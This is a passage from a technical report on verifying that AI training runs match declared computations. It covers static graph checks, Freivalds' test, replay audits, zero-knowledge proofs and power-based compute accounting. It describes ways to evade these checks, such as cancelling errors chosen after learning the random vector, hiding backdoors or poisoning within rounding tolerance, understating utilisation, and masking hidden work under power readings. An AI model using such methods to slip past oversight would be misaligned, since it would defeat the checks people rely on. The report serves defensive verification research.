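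A graph can still contain useful limits even if it can't specify each token's exact route. Suppose eight accelerators hold one expert each, and the router sends every token to two experts. For 1,000 tokens, the experts will process exactly 2,000 copies, so the verifier can calculate the total FLOP. It can't know the load on each accelerator, which could range from zero to 1,000 tokens. TrainVerify and Scalify both handled mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that routing is less of an obstacle to static checks than Petrie and Aarne imply.

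Reinforcement learning is harder to check in advance because a model may solve one problem in 500 tokens and need 30,000 for another, and it may run programs whose results determine what it does next. The operator could declare a maximum length for each attempt. But if the maximum is 32,000 tokens and the average is 4,000, the declared FLOP for generating attempts will be eight times too high, and a run well within the limit might fail the check.

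The way a cluster divides its work can also change during training. *DynaTrain* (2026) describes a system that switches to a new arrangement in less than a second, for example when accelerators become unavailable or when reinforcement learning moves to a different phase. An eight-hour equivalence check is too slow to run at each switch. The operator could declare a set of arrangements in advance and have each one checked, along with the procedure for moving the weights between them. Any arrangement outside the set would have to wait for approval.

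### Does Rice's theorem rule out static checks?

Petrie and Aarne raise a more fundamental objection based on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can decide for every program whether it will start a forbidden training run. For any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P and then, if P finishes, starts a forbidden run. To decide whether Q breaks the rule, a checker has to decide whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

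Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much this matters for AI workloads. It probably matters less than it first appears, because a graph with a fixed number of operations always finishes, and a verifier can add up its FLOP. The checker also doesn't have to give a correct answer for every program. It can reject any program it can't analyse, including Q, and leave the operator to write a clearer one.

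The theorem does become relevant if developers insist on arbitrary code with loops that run until some condition is met. Even a question with a definite answer may take too long to settle. Two finite programs that accept 1,000 bits of input have 2^1000 cases to compare, and an adversary can write programs that have no convenient shortcut. The practical question is whether developers can do their work with programs that are easy to analyse. A dynamic declaration avoids the problem by recording which branch the program took instead of predicting it.

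Other properties can't be checked from the graph because they depend on the training data. A model trained on poetry and one trained on instructions for making pathogens can have identical graphs, with the same operations on arrays of the same sizes. Analyzing the graph alone therefore couldn't establish that one is safe and the other isn't. It could confirm that the developer ran an agreed safety test, but that is only as useful as the test itself.

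### Frameworks that allow only checkable programs

The hardware could accept only programs written in a restricted framework, so that it doesn't have to analyze arbitrary code. Petrie and Aarne describe two versions of this approach. The framework could leave out features that make checking difficult, such as loops whose length depends on the data. It could also require developers to enter facts that a rule depends on, such as the number of layers, and build the program from those entries so that the entries must match the program.

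A restricted framework would make checks more reliable and reduce false alarms. Accelerators mostly perform a small range of operations on large arrays, so Petrie and Aarne think a library of approved operations could be fairly short. They suggest adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch, but warn that its code was not designed to withstand attacks and might contain vulnerabilities.

The main burden falls on developers, who constantly invent new methods and write their own kernels. Petrie and Aarne guess that a burden becomes significant at 1% to 2% of costs in ordinary circumstances, at 5% if regulations require the system, and at 20% if it has high-level support. Banning mixture-of-experts routing would raise costs by far more than any of these figures. In the example with eight experts, sending every token to all eight instead of two would quadruple the experts' computation.

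A compromise is to give each expert a fixed number of places, so that the graph is the same for every batch. With 300 places per expert, the eight experts would always process 2,400 tokens, including padding, which is 20% more than the 2,000 needed. However, an expert could not process any tokens beyond its first 300, which might make the model slightly worse.

The AIBoMGen service is an extreme version of a restricted framework because it accepts no code from its users, and it might suit routine fine-tuning. A more realistic framework for frontier research would allow new operations after someone had proved what they do. The low cost of the attempts in *LARK* makes this more plausible than it was when Petrie and Aarne proposed the idea in 2025.

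### Static checks and provenance records

A provenance record is another way to enforce a FLOP limit. It doesn't require the operator to describe the program in advance, though checking the graph before training has other strengths.

| | Static check | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator provides in advance | A description of the whole computation | Explanations for external data, if the rules require them |
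| What the hardware has to do | Run the declared graph and nothing else | Count operations accurately and pass signed logs between accelerators |
| When it catches a run over the FLOP limit | Before training | When the count reaches the limit, or later if the hardware doesn't enforce it |
| Data-dependent work | Gives a maximum | Gives the amount performed |
| Rules it suits | Permitted operations, required tests and connections | FLOP totals and sources of data |

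Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and an operator plans a 100-day run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A static check would reject the plan before training started. A device that enforced the limit with a FLOP log would stop the run after 50 days, leaving the operator with a half-trained model. If the log could only report the total, a regulator might not learn of the violation until the model was finished.

A cluster could pass the static check with a harmless graph and then run something else, a weakness the log doesn't share. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the run matches the graph. The random replays in *Training Witnesses* are one way to do this, because the system first commits to the declared training step in a form it can repeat exactly.

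A declared graph and a log can fill some of each other's gaps when used together. For reinforcement learning, an operator could declare a maximum of 9 × 10^25 FLOP before the run, and the log might show afterwards that the run used only 3 × 10^25. If the log showed more than the declared maximum, the verifier would know that the cluster had done something outside the graph. The graph could also determine which accelerators receive one another's session keys, so that an undeclared transfer could not be decrypted.

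A graph can also correct the log's tendency to overcount FLOP when two jobs exchange a short status message. If the graph shows that the message contains only a temperature reading, and the hardware confirms that the accelerators followed the graph, the verifier can safely leave the first job's FLOP out of the second job's total.

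## Checking that the hardware ran what was declared

To confirm that a run matches its declared graph, a verifier can check operations as the cluster performs them, replay parts of the run afterwards, or ask for a mathematical proof that the results are correct. Researchers have tried replay and proofs on fine-tuning jobs for models with up to about 14 billion weights. Checks during the run would need guarantee processors, which are still only a design, but researchers have tested the underlying mathematics on ordinary GPUs.

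### Declaring each operation as it happens

In a dynamic declaration, the CPU or accelerator sends the guarantee processor a short statement about each operation, such as which two matrices the accelerator is multiplying and where it will store the result. The guarantee processor checks the statement and adds it to a log. The log can therefore include work that nobody could have listed in a static declaration, such as the route each token took through a mixture-of-experts model.

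Petrie and Aarne think this kind of logging, combined with automated checks, would be the most significant breakthrough flexHEG research could achieve. Their 20-person-year project to build a graph language and checker would start by measuring exactly when kernels run and when memory changes on several types of accelerator.

The interlocks' authenticated encryption already covers transfers between accelerators. For calculations, the guarantee processor could treat the kernels sent to the accelerator as a record of the work done, but this relies on the accelerator running them as sent, as does counting FLOP this way. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could read the inputs and results from the accelerator's memory and recompute a random share of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be as fast as one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would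 let it repeat about 0.5% of the work.

Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns each takes about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP and produces 67 million entries. Recomputing 1,000 random entries takes 0.0015% as much work and would almost certainly expose an accelerator that got 1% of the entries wrong, but it would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry.

Timing is also a difficulty because accelerators work on many operations at once, so the inputs may have changed by the time the guarantee processor reads them. Pausing the accelerator for each check would slow training, but letting it continue might give an attacker time to substitute other data.

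### Freivalds' test

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check every entry of a matrix product at once without repeating the multiplication. Suppose an accelerator multiplies A by B and returns C. The checker picks a random vector r, a column of zeros and ones, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. The two sides always match if C is the true product, and they differ with probability at least one half if C is wrong anywhere.

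A two-by-two example shows where the half comes from. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the checker finds the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), because the zero in r multiplies the column containing the error. Half of the possible vectors have a zero in that position and miss the error, so the chance that ten independent random vectors all miss it is 1 in 1,024.

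For n × n matrices, the ordinary multiplication takes about 2n³ FLOP. The test needs three products of a matrix and a vector, at about 2n² FLOP each, so the saving is

2n³ / 6n² = n/3

For n = 8,192, the test takes about 2,700 times fewer operations than recomputing the product, or 270 times fewer with ten vectors.

The test saves much less time than this suggests, because the checker has to read all three matrices, which take up about 400 megabytes at two bytes per entry. An H100 running at full speed does the multiplication in about 1.1 milliseconds and can read the matrices from its own memory in about 0.13 milliseconds. Reading them over PCIe takes about 3.1 milliseconds, which is longer than the multiplication. A guarantee processor on the network card could therefore test only a sample of the products, even if it used the whole connection.

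*Maverick* (2026) points out that Freivalds' test saves nothing when the original operation multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because the check takes as much work as the calculation. This makes the test less useful when a model writes an answer one token at a time. Training suits the test better because it processes thousands of tokens together.

The checker also needs the actual numbers. As *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains, an auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights, such as a hash, can't multiply them by a random vector. A guarantee processor inside the enclosure could read the weights and sign the test result without revealing the weights to the verifier.

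### What rounding does to the test

Accelerators round each number to a few digits, so the two sides of Freivalds' test rarely match exactly, even when the accelerator has run the declared computation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) gives two remedies. The accelerator can use modular arithmetic, in which whole numbers wrap around at a large prime and nothing is rounded, or the checker can accept differences below a small tolerance. Modular arithmetic would require developers to convert their models to whole numbers, so a tolerance is more practical for ordinary training.

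Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, replaced the zeros and ones with random numbers from a bell curve. With exact arithmetic, this version has essentially no chance of missing an error. With rounding, the chance p of missing one is

p ≤ 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

Here ε is the uncertainty from rounding, σ depends on the size of the error in C, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The test misses the error at most 8% of the time if σ is ten times ε, and at most 0.8% of the time if σ is 100 times ε. Large errors are therefore easy to find, and repeating the test helps find smaller ones.

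The tolerance can come from measurements. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) ran correct multiplications on NVIDIA workstation GPUs and set the tolerance at three times the largest discrepancy they observed. Flipping one bit in a correct product in FP16, a 16-bit number format, raised the discrepancy from 3.1 × 10^-4 to 2.0 × 10^-3. This exceeded the tolerance of 6.1 × 10^-4, so the test detected the error.

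BF16, another 16-bit format common in training, keeps fewer digits. Alpay and Başaran measured a typical discrepancy of 1.5 × 10^-3 for BF16 products of 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. Three times this is 4.6 × 10^-3, so an error as large as the one from their bit flip would have passed. The test should still work well for detecting an accelerator that skips a multiplication or uses the wrong weights, since either would usually produce a much larger discrepancy. It is less reliable for detecting small, deliberate changes.

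An adversary who learns r before producing C can evade the test by choosing errors that cancel when multiplied by r. In Alpay and Başaran's experiments, such an attacker passed off a product that was wrong by 50% of its overall size, and a coordinated version of the attack fooled four checkers at once. The guarantee processor should keep r secret until C is fixed, or calculate r from a hash of C so that any change to C also changes r.

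Freivalds' test covers only matrix products, but these account for most of the computation in training. A guarantee processor could recompute many of the other operations or use simpler checks, such as confirming that attention weights add up to one. Alpay and Başaran also introduced a fault that recurred identically on every run of an attention calculation. Comparing repeated runs didn't reveal the fault, but it raised the discrepancy between the output and an independent calculation from 0.002 to 0.22.

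### How long the log would be

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of the graph's size is based on ten kernels a second, which measurements from running trained models suggest is far too low. *TaxBreak* (2026) reports that OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, launched 9,305 kernels for every token it produced on an H100. In a separate test with GPT-2 on an H200, the software spent about 13.7 microseconds on each launch, so one CPU thread launching continuously at that speed could launch about 73,000 kernels a second.

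Training uses larger matrices, so each kernel runs longer. If the average kernel took one millisecond, an accelerator would run about 1,000 a second. At Petrie and Aarne's figure of one kilobyte per kernel, the log would grow as follows.

| Kernels per second | Log per accelerator | Log for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Petrie and Aarne's estimate) | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s |
| 1,000 (one per millisecond) | 1 MB/s | 100 GB/s |
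| 73,000 (one CPU thread at full speed) | 73 MB/s | 7.3 TB/s |

At the middle rate of one megabyte a second, 90 days of records would take up 7.8 terabytes, which could be stored locally on a single large solid-state drive. Collecting all the records in one place would be much harder, so Petrie and Aarne expect the guarantee processors to divide the analysis among themselves and combine summaries, perhaps whenever the cluster saves the model.

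The log could also be much shorter, because the same kernels run repeatedly. In *TaxBreak*'s test of OLMoE, the record of 93,053 kernel launches contained only about 200 distinct names (0.2%). The log could describe each kernel once and then refer to it by number. If each later entry took 50 bytes, logging 1,000 kernels a second would take 50 kilobytes a second per accelerator, or five gigabytes a second across 100,000 accelerators.

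The number of log entries also depends on how programmers write the kernels. *FlashMoE* (2025) describes a single kernel that does the work of up to 550 separate ones. Combining kernels shortens the log but makes the checks harder, because a combined kernel can keep intermediate results inside the chip without writing them to main memory. A guarantee processor that reads only main memory would then have to check a long chain of operations from just its first input and final output.

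### Reading memory that the operator controls

All these checks depend on the guarantee processor reading the real contents of the accelerator's memory. NVIDIA lets other devices read GPU memory through direct memory access, which bypasses the CPU. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake the data the guarantee processor receives, because each request passes through several components before reaching the memory. At the time of their report, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked direct access by third-party devices, so NVIDIA might have to change that mode.

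It is unclear how much an attacker could gain from faking memory reads. The false matrices would have to pass Freivalds' test and agree with the data the interlock had observed on the network. If the accelerator had to commit to a hash of every result before the guarantee processor revealed which ones it would check, the attacker might have to perform the whole declared computation to produce convincing answers. Without those commitments, the accelerator could wait for a request and calculate only the part being checked. Petrie and Aarne leave open how difficult it would be to falsify the overall graph, and suggest comparing the reads with timing, power use and the kernels sent to the chip.

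*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a checker that wouldn't have to rely on those other components. An open-source guarantee chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon, would sit beneath the stacks of high-bandwidth memory inside an accelerator. It could observe memory traffic directly, take snapshots, and check randomly chosen calculations and transfers, even if the main chip were untrusted. Because memory stacks follow a common standard, the same chiplet could work with several makers' accelerators. Its position inside the package would make tampering difficult.

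This would also remove the PCIe bottleneck. At the H100's memory speed, the chiplet could read the three matrices in the earlier example about 23 times faster than a network card could. But it would still miss results that never left the main chip, and it couldn't be added to existing accelerators. Memory manufacturers would have to build it into new products, which makes it a longer-term option than a modified network card.

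### Replaying part of a run

A verifier can avoid most of these timing problems by checking the work later. In Shavit's scheme, the accelerators take snapshots of the weights at unpredictable times and store the snapshots' hashes securely. The operator keeps the full snapshots, data and code. At an audit, the operator hands over two snapshots, and the verifier checks them against the stored hashes. The verifier then repeats the training steps from the earlier snapshot and compares the result with the later one.

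The snapshots have to include the weights and, for most training programs, running averages of past gradients, because these averages affect the next update. If each weight and its two averages take four bytes apiece, a snapshot of a 400-billion-weight model takes up 4.8 terabytes. The hashes take up very little space, but the operator would need about six petabytes to keep hourly snapshots of a 54-day run.

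Replaying 1% of a run takes about 1% of the original computation and requires hardware that both the operator and the verifier trust. Baker and colleagues propose small, jointly secured clusters for this purpose. Without them, the verifier's inspectors would see the operator's weights, data and code. Petrie and Aarne also expect manual audits to take skilled engineers a long time, especially if every developer uses a different architecture. They suggest keeping the records sealed, like an aircraft's black box, unless there is an incident, or releasing them after a delay, when they would be less useful to competitors.

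Replay became more prominent in 2021, when researchers proposed proof-of-learning. The trainer saved checkpoints along with the data used between them, and a verifier repeated selected steps, which meant accepting small numerical differences. The method assumed that forging a convincing record would take at least as much work as training the model, but other researchers later found ways to forge records with less work. Choi and colleagues' rule that the data must determine the random seed makes some forgeries harder, but Baker and colleagues' list of open problems still includes detecting code and data designed to fool partial replay.

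If two parties independently run the whole computation, a referee can settle a disagreement between them by repeating a single step. The parties compare hashes at the halfway point to find out which half contains the first difference, then keep dividing that half in the same way. For a run of 937,500 steps, about 20 comparisons will find the first disputed step. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, methods of this kind need only one honest party. However, the second run doubles the computation, and the second party needs a copy of the data and initial weights, which a rival government is unlikely to get.

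### An auditable fine-tuning service

AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues built to check cloud fine-tuning, can also check a model's answers. It repeats only small parts of the work in a TEE because training there would be much too slow. Training even ViT-Large, a small image model, took 31 times as long inside the TEE as on ordinary hardware.

The system divides training into a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. A block might cover four layers for eight steps. For each block, AFTUNE works as follows:

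1. At each step, it records the activations and gradients that cross the edges of the block. It also records the weights and the optimiser's running averages at the beginning and end of the block.
2. It divides each large array into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and hashes the list of results. The company sends the final hashes to the customer before learning which blocks the customer will check.
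3. After training, the customer picks some blocks. The TEE loads the recorded data for each one and checks it against the hashes.
4. The TEE repeats the block's calculations and compares the results with the recorded ones.

The hashes must match exactly, because the recorded data shouldn't have changed. The recalculated numbers may differ slightly, so the TEE measures their relative error:

‖recalculated − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖ ≤ τ

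The double bars mean an array's overall size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The threshold τ depends on the number format.

If a company hashed invented results for one block, it would have to alter the neighbouring blocks to match, because the output of each block is the input to the next. The chain begins with a base model whose hash the customer already knows, so the false record must contain at least one block whose output doesn't follow from its input. Checking that block will reveal the error if it is larger than the threshold.

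The size of the blocks determines the cost. Larger blocks have fewer edges to hash and store but take longer to check.

| Model | Block size | Training slowdown | Storage for 2,048 samples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
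| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

This overhead is reasonable for a fine-tuning service, but the storage would become a problem in a large training run. At Qwen3-14B's lower rate, a billion samples would produce about 87 petabytes of records. The operator could save checkpoints less often and recalculate the missing ones when necessary, but these would have to match their hashes exactly, which requires training to be perfectly repeatable.

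The chance of catching a violation depends on how many blocks it affects. Using Llama-3.1-8B as an example, Jin and colleagues calculate that if a company skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of exposing it. Changing 10% of the weights at a single step is much harder to detect, because it may affect only one block. Even checking half the blocks gives only a 50% chance of catching that change.

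Customers are more likely to find a problem if they know what kind to look for. For example, if a company poisons 10% of the training data, checking a random 20% of all blocks has a 36% chance of finding the problem. Checking a 10% sample of only the blocks that receive the training data raises the chance to 98%. Choosing the blocks after training ends is safer, because the company might otherwise learn from the TEE's activity which blocks the customer tends to check.

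Jin and colleagues also tried to hide attacks within the allowance for rounding. In training, the changes needed to plant a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than ordinary numerical errors, even in BF16. For inference, however, BF16 errors were often as large as the changes needed to alter a model's answer, so no threshold could separate the two cleanly. FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, solved the problem by reducing the errors by three to four orders of magnitude, but accelerators run much more slowly in that format.

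AFTUNE relies on a TEE, and its threat model excludes attacks that break the TEE. A state verifier would therefore want to run the same checks in a jointly secured cluster or sealed guarantee processor instead. AFTUNE's block structure would still help, because a small trusted machine could check a few layers without loading the whole model.

### Why identical runs give different numbers

A computer can get a different total by adding the same numbers in a different order. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding.

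An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. The order can also change with the number of accelerators, the batch size, or the kernel that the software selects as fastest. A different order can change the sum slightly, and this difference carries into later calculations and can grow over many steps.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026) collects measurements from several research groups. In one experiment, researchers ran a seven-billion-weight reasoning model with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs diverged on 96.6% of the test questions in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. In another, 1,000 small neural networks trained with non-repeatable operations all ended up with different weights, although their errors fell in almost the same way. A verifier that compared only hashes of the final weights would therefore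 have rejected every replay.

Most of the arithmetic may be easier to reproduce than these results suggest. Alpay and Başaran found that repeated matrix multiplications gave identical bits every time, both on the same GPU and on a second GPU of the same model. Results varied only for operations in which many parts of the chip added numbers to the same memory location in no fixed order.

Programmers can write deterministic kernels, which always add numbers in the same order, but these are often slower. *Kernel Contracts* reports that determinism reduced the speed of the backward pass in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, by up to 37.9% on an H800 GPU. The slowdown for a whole training step would be smaller, since attention is only part of the work. For inference, kernels that give the same answer regardless of batch size made a complete system 1.6 to 2.1 times slower.

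To make a replay possible, the operator would also have to log the random seeds, the order of the data, the software versions and the kernels that the software selected. The log would have to include how the cluster divided the model, the order in which the accelerators added their gradients, and any change in the cluster's arrangement after a device failed. A smaller cluster could then reproduce the same additions in the same order, but more slowly.

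Researchers have demonstrated this kind of check more fully for inference than for training. Working batch-independent inference kernels already exist, and an inference check has to reproduce only one forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, weight updates and sums across many accelerators, and any mismatch carries over to the next step. *Training Witnesses* repeated individual updates exactly, but its largest test used two GPUs. Jin and colleagues scaled to a model with 14 billion weights by accepting small errors. Neither experiment resembled a run on thousands of accelerators with several failures a day.

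Hardware faults can also make an honest operator fail a check. *Kernel Contracts* notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in its 54-day Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. A verifier should therefore treat one bad result as a reason to investigate further. Faults would tend to cluster on particular devices, whereas cheating would presumably produce errors that benefit the operator.

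### Proving training without trusting the hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem of untrusted chips altogether. The prover could run the computation on a compromised accelerator, and a false result would still fail the mathematical check. The proof also hides the weights and data. For a training step, the prover typically does the following:

1. It rewrites the step as equations in modular arithmetic, including the forward pass, backward pass and weight update.
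2. It commits to the data, weights and intermediate results, so that it can't change them later.
3. It proves the matrix products with a method called sumcheck. As in Freivalds' test, random challenges replace a full recalculation. Each challenge halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.
4. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, it proves that each input and output appears in an agreed table.

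The verifier can usually check the finished proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives several reasons, including that modular arithmetic makes poor use of circuits designed for AI and that the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a seven-billion-weight model involved allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which was possible on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handled one layer at a time.

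The largest training proofs that the same paper reviews cover models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The models were trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. One proof system, VeriLoRA, took 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step on an A100, a GPU from 2020. Proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as running it. Another, VFT, took 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. The largest proof for a form of training that updates the whole model while protecting the privacy of individual samples covered a model with only 11.2 million weights.

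If a proof takes 1,000 times the original computation, proving Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on the same GPUs would take about 148 years. The overhead would probably be higher for full training, because all the weights change at every step, so the prover can't keep reusing commitments to a fixed base model.

Proofs of inference are improving faster. An earlier system needed almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also lists a system from Attestable that handles the 31-billion-weight model Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens a second on one H100. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only a random selection of a model's layers, and covers models with up to 70 billion weights.

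Sampling could help with training too. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computation as running it, proving a random one in every 1,000 steps would take about as much computation as the training itself. In a run of 937,500 steps, these proofs would have a 99.99% chance of exposing an operator that falsified 1% of the steps. The operator would still have to commit to the weights after every step before learning which steps to prove, and to show that each step started from the weights the previous step produced.

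Current systems also prove the computation for a version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed-point numbers (those with a set number of decimal places). If the cluster trained in BF16, the proof would describe a slightly different computation. Developers would need to train in a format that the proof system can reproduce, or the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to allow.

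### Cost, trust and secrecy

| | Recomputation during the run | Replay afterwards | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Small for each matrix product, though memory reads limit how many the processor can check | In proportion to the share repeated, plus an 11% to 36% slowdown for record-keeping in Jin and colleagues' language-model tests | About 1,000 times the original step in VeriLoRA |
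| What the verifier must trust | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and its access to memory | The machine that repeats the work | The cryptography and the software that turns the program into equations |
| What the verifier learns | Only the signed result, if the processor keeps the data inside the enclosure | The weights, data and code, unless a TEE or jointly trusted cluster does the replay | Little beyond the statement proved |
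| Largest relevant test | Individual matrix products and attention operations on GPUs | Fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model | LoRA fine-tuning of a 13-billion-weight model |

For a first system, replay in a jointly secured cluster looks the most practical. The only change it needs to the accelerators is a trustworthy way to record hashes, and operators can adjust the overhead by choosing how much to repeat. Recomputation would give faster warnings and expose less information, but it depends on hardware that nobody has built for this purpose. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for short, very important computations, such as showing that a committed model achieved a particular score on a safety test.

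None of these methods measures how much of the hardware's capacity the declared training used. An operator that finished each declared step in 60% of the time it reported could pass every check on the results and use the remaining 40% to train another model.

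## Checking that nothing undeclared was run

A proof about a declared run covers only the hardware and hours the run used. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, and its operator declares a training run on 8,000 of them for 20 days of a 30-day month. A zero-knowledge proof of every step would cover those 160,000 accelerator-days but give the verifier no information about the other 140,000, in which the operator could have trained a second model. Provenance records have the same gap, because an operator that keeps the second model secret can keep its record secret too.

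The verifier therefore has to start from the hardware and establish what all of it was doing. Researchers have proposed accounting schemes and a traffic recorder for this, but these are still designs. In 2026, however, several teams used real GPUs to measure how well power draw and routine telemetry distinguish training from other work, usually testing one GPU or server at a time.

### Compute accounting

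Baker and colleagues call the basic method compute accounting. The verifier works out how much computation the known hardware could have done, subtracts what the operator has declared and proved, and looks at what is left. Tracking electricity or algorithms instead would be possible in principle but more intrusive, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no physical space.

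Guarantee processors could make the accounts nearly exact. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a developer that wants to prove it has never trained a model above some FLOP limit. The developer would show that none of its recorded workloads contributed to such a run, and that those workloads together add up to the full capacity of its data centres. The guarantee processors could also certify that a chip was idle or offline. A company that uses its chips only for physical simulations could prove in the same way that it did no AI work in a given month.

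Without guarantee processors, the accounts depend on an estimate of how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose the 10,000 accelerators can each do at most 10^15 FLOP a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. In 30 days they have 7.2 million accelerator-hours between them. The operator declares that they were idle for 0.4 million hours, answered customers' queries for 1.2 million, and spent the rest on a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier has replayed parts of the run and accepts the FLOP figure. The time it took depends on utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that the software achieved:

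hours = declared FLOP / (maximum FLOP per hour × utilisation)

| Millions of accelerator-hours | At 40% utilisation | At 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| Idle | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Answering queries | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Declared training | 5.56 | 4.44 |
| Unexplained | 0.04 | 1.16 |

If the software ran at 40%, almost nothing is unaccounted for. If it ran at 50% and the operator claimed 40%, the operator had 1.16 million spare hours, enough for another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a quarter of the declared run. The declaration would be the same in both cases. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the same discrepancy would add up to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 12 such months.

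Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest three ways to deal with this variation.

The verifier could assume that the operator's software is efficient, say 50%, and calculate the expected hours from that. An operator then couldn't gain hidden time by understating its efficiency, but an honest one that only reached 40% would have 1.16 million hours it couldn't explain. To avoid false accusations, the verifier could base its estimate on what similar clusters have achieved, and help slower operators catch up. Between rival states, that help would mean handing over a fairly modest amount of technology.

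Alternatively, the verifier could estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. But chips may recompute results to save memory, which raises the number of operations above the declared total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues would cap the ratio of performed to declared operations. A cap of one would prevent developers from passing off undeclared work as recomputation, but it would make training considerably less efficient. The cap is better suited to chips that only answer queries, since they don't normally recompute anything.

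The third approach is to check that the power draw follows the pattern expected of the declared work. The verifier could find the expected pattern by running the same work on similar hardware that it trusts.

All three approaches need power meters. One meter for a whole building is easy to install, but its reading includes the cooling and the CPUs. Metering every chip separately could mean altering the design of thousands of servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters' logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do with their instruments. The owner could open a random sample of the meters to check that they only measure power.

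### How much work a power meter can miss

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much the energy per operation varies on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Switching from 8-bit to 32-bit numbers raised it by a factor of 13.5, and the values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.9. The same meter reading can therefore result from many different amounts of work.

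They then calculated the most hidden work that a reading could fail to exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity:

β = min[ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work used. Each declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when it isn't calculating. The first expression in the brackets is the amount of hidden work that fits within the uncertainty about energy, and the second is the amount that fits in the remaining time. As the operator declares more work, the first grows and the second shrinks. The factor γ allows for hidden work in a faster number format.

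On the A100, r_low and r_high were 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, r_hidden was 0.51, b was about 0.26 and γ was 2. The two expressions are equal when the declared work uses 42% of the chip, which gives β = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because it is measured relative to the chip's capacity in the declared format, and hidden work in the faster format performs twice as many operations in the same time.

This bound is deliberately pessimistic, since no real workload may be able to combine all the worst values. But in a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues fitted hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity into a run that used no more energy than an honest one. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, even when the verifier already knows that the declared work ran and which number format it used.

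More information lowers the bound considerably. It falls to 0.34 if the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own hardware and knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. If the hidden work is assumed to use as much energy per operation as the language-model layers the team measured, the bound falls to 0.071, and better knowledge of the idle power brings it to 0.059. However, nobody has a deployable way to confirm the clock speed, and if the verifier doesn't know it, repeating the work still leaves the bound at about 1.

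The measurements came from one type of GPU in one cluster, and the team read the energy from the chip's own counter, which an operator might falsify. They don't offer a bound for a whole data centre. If the most favourable result, 0.059, held for 100,000 accelerators with a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP a second each, an operator could still hide up to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so that result could not on its own rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP.

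### Recording the traffic at the boundary

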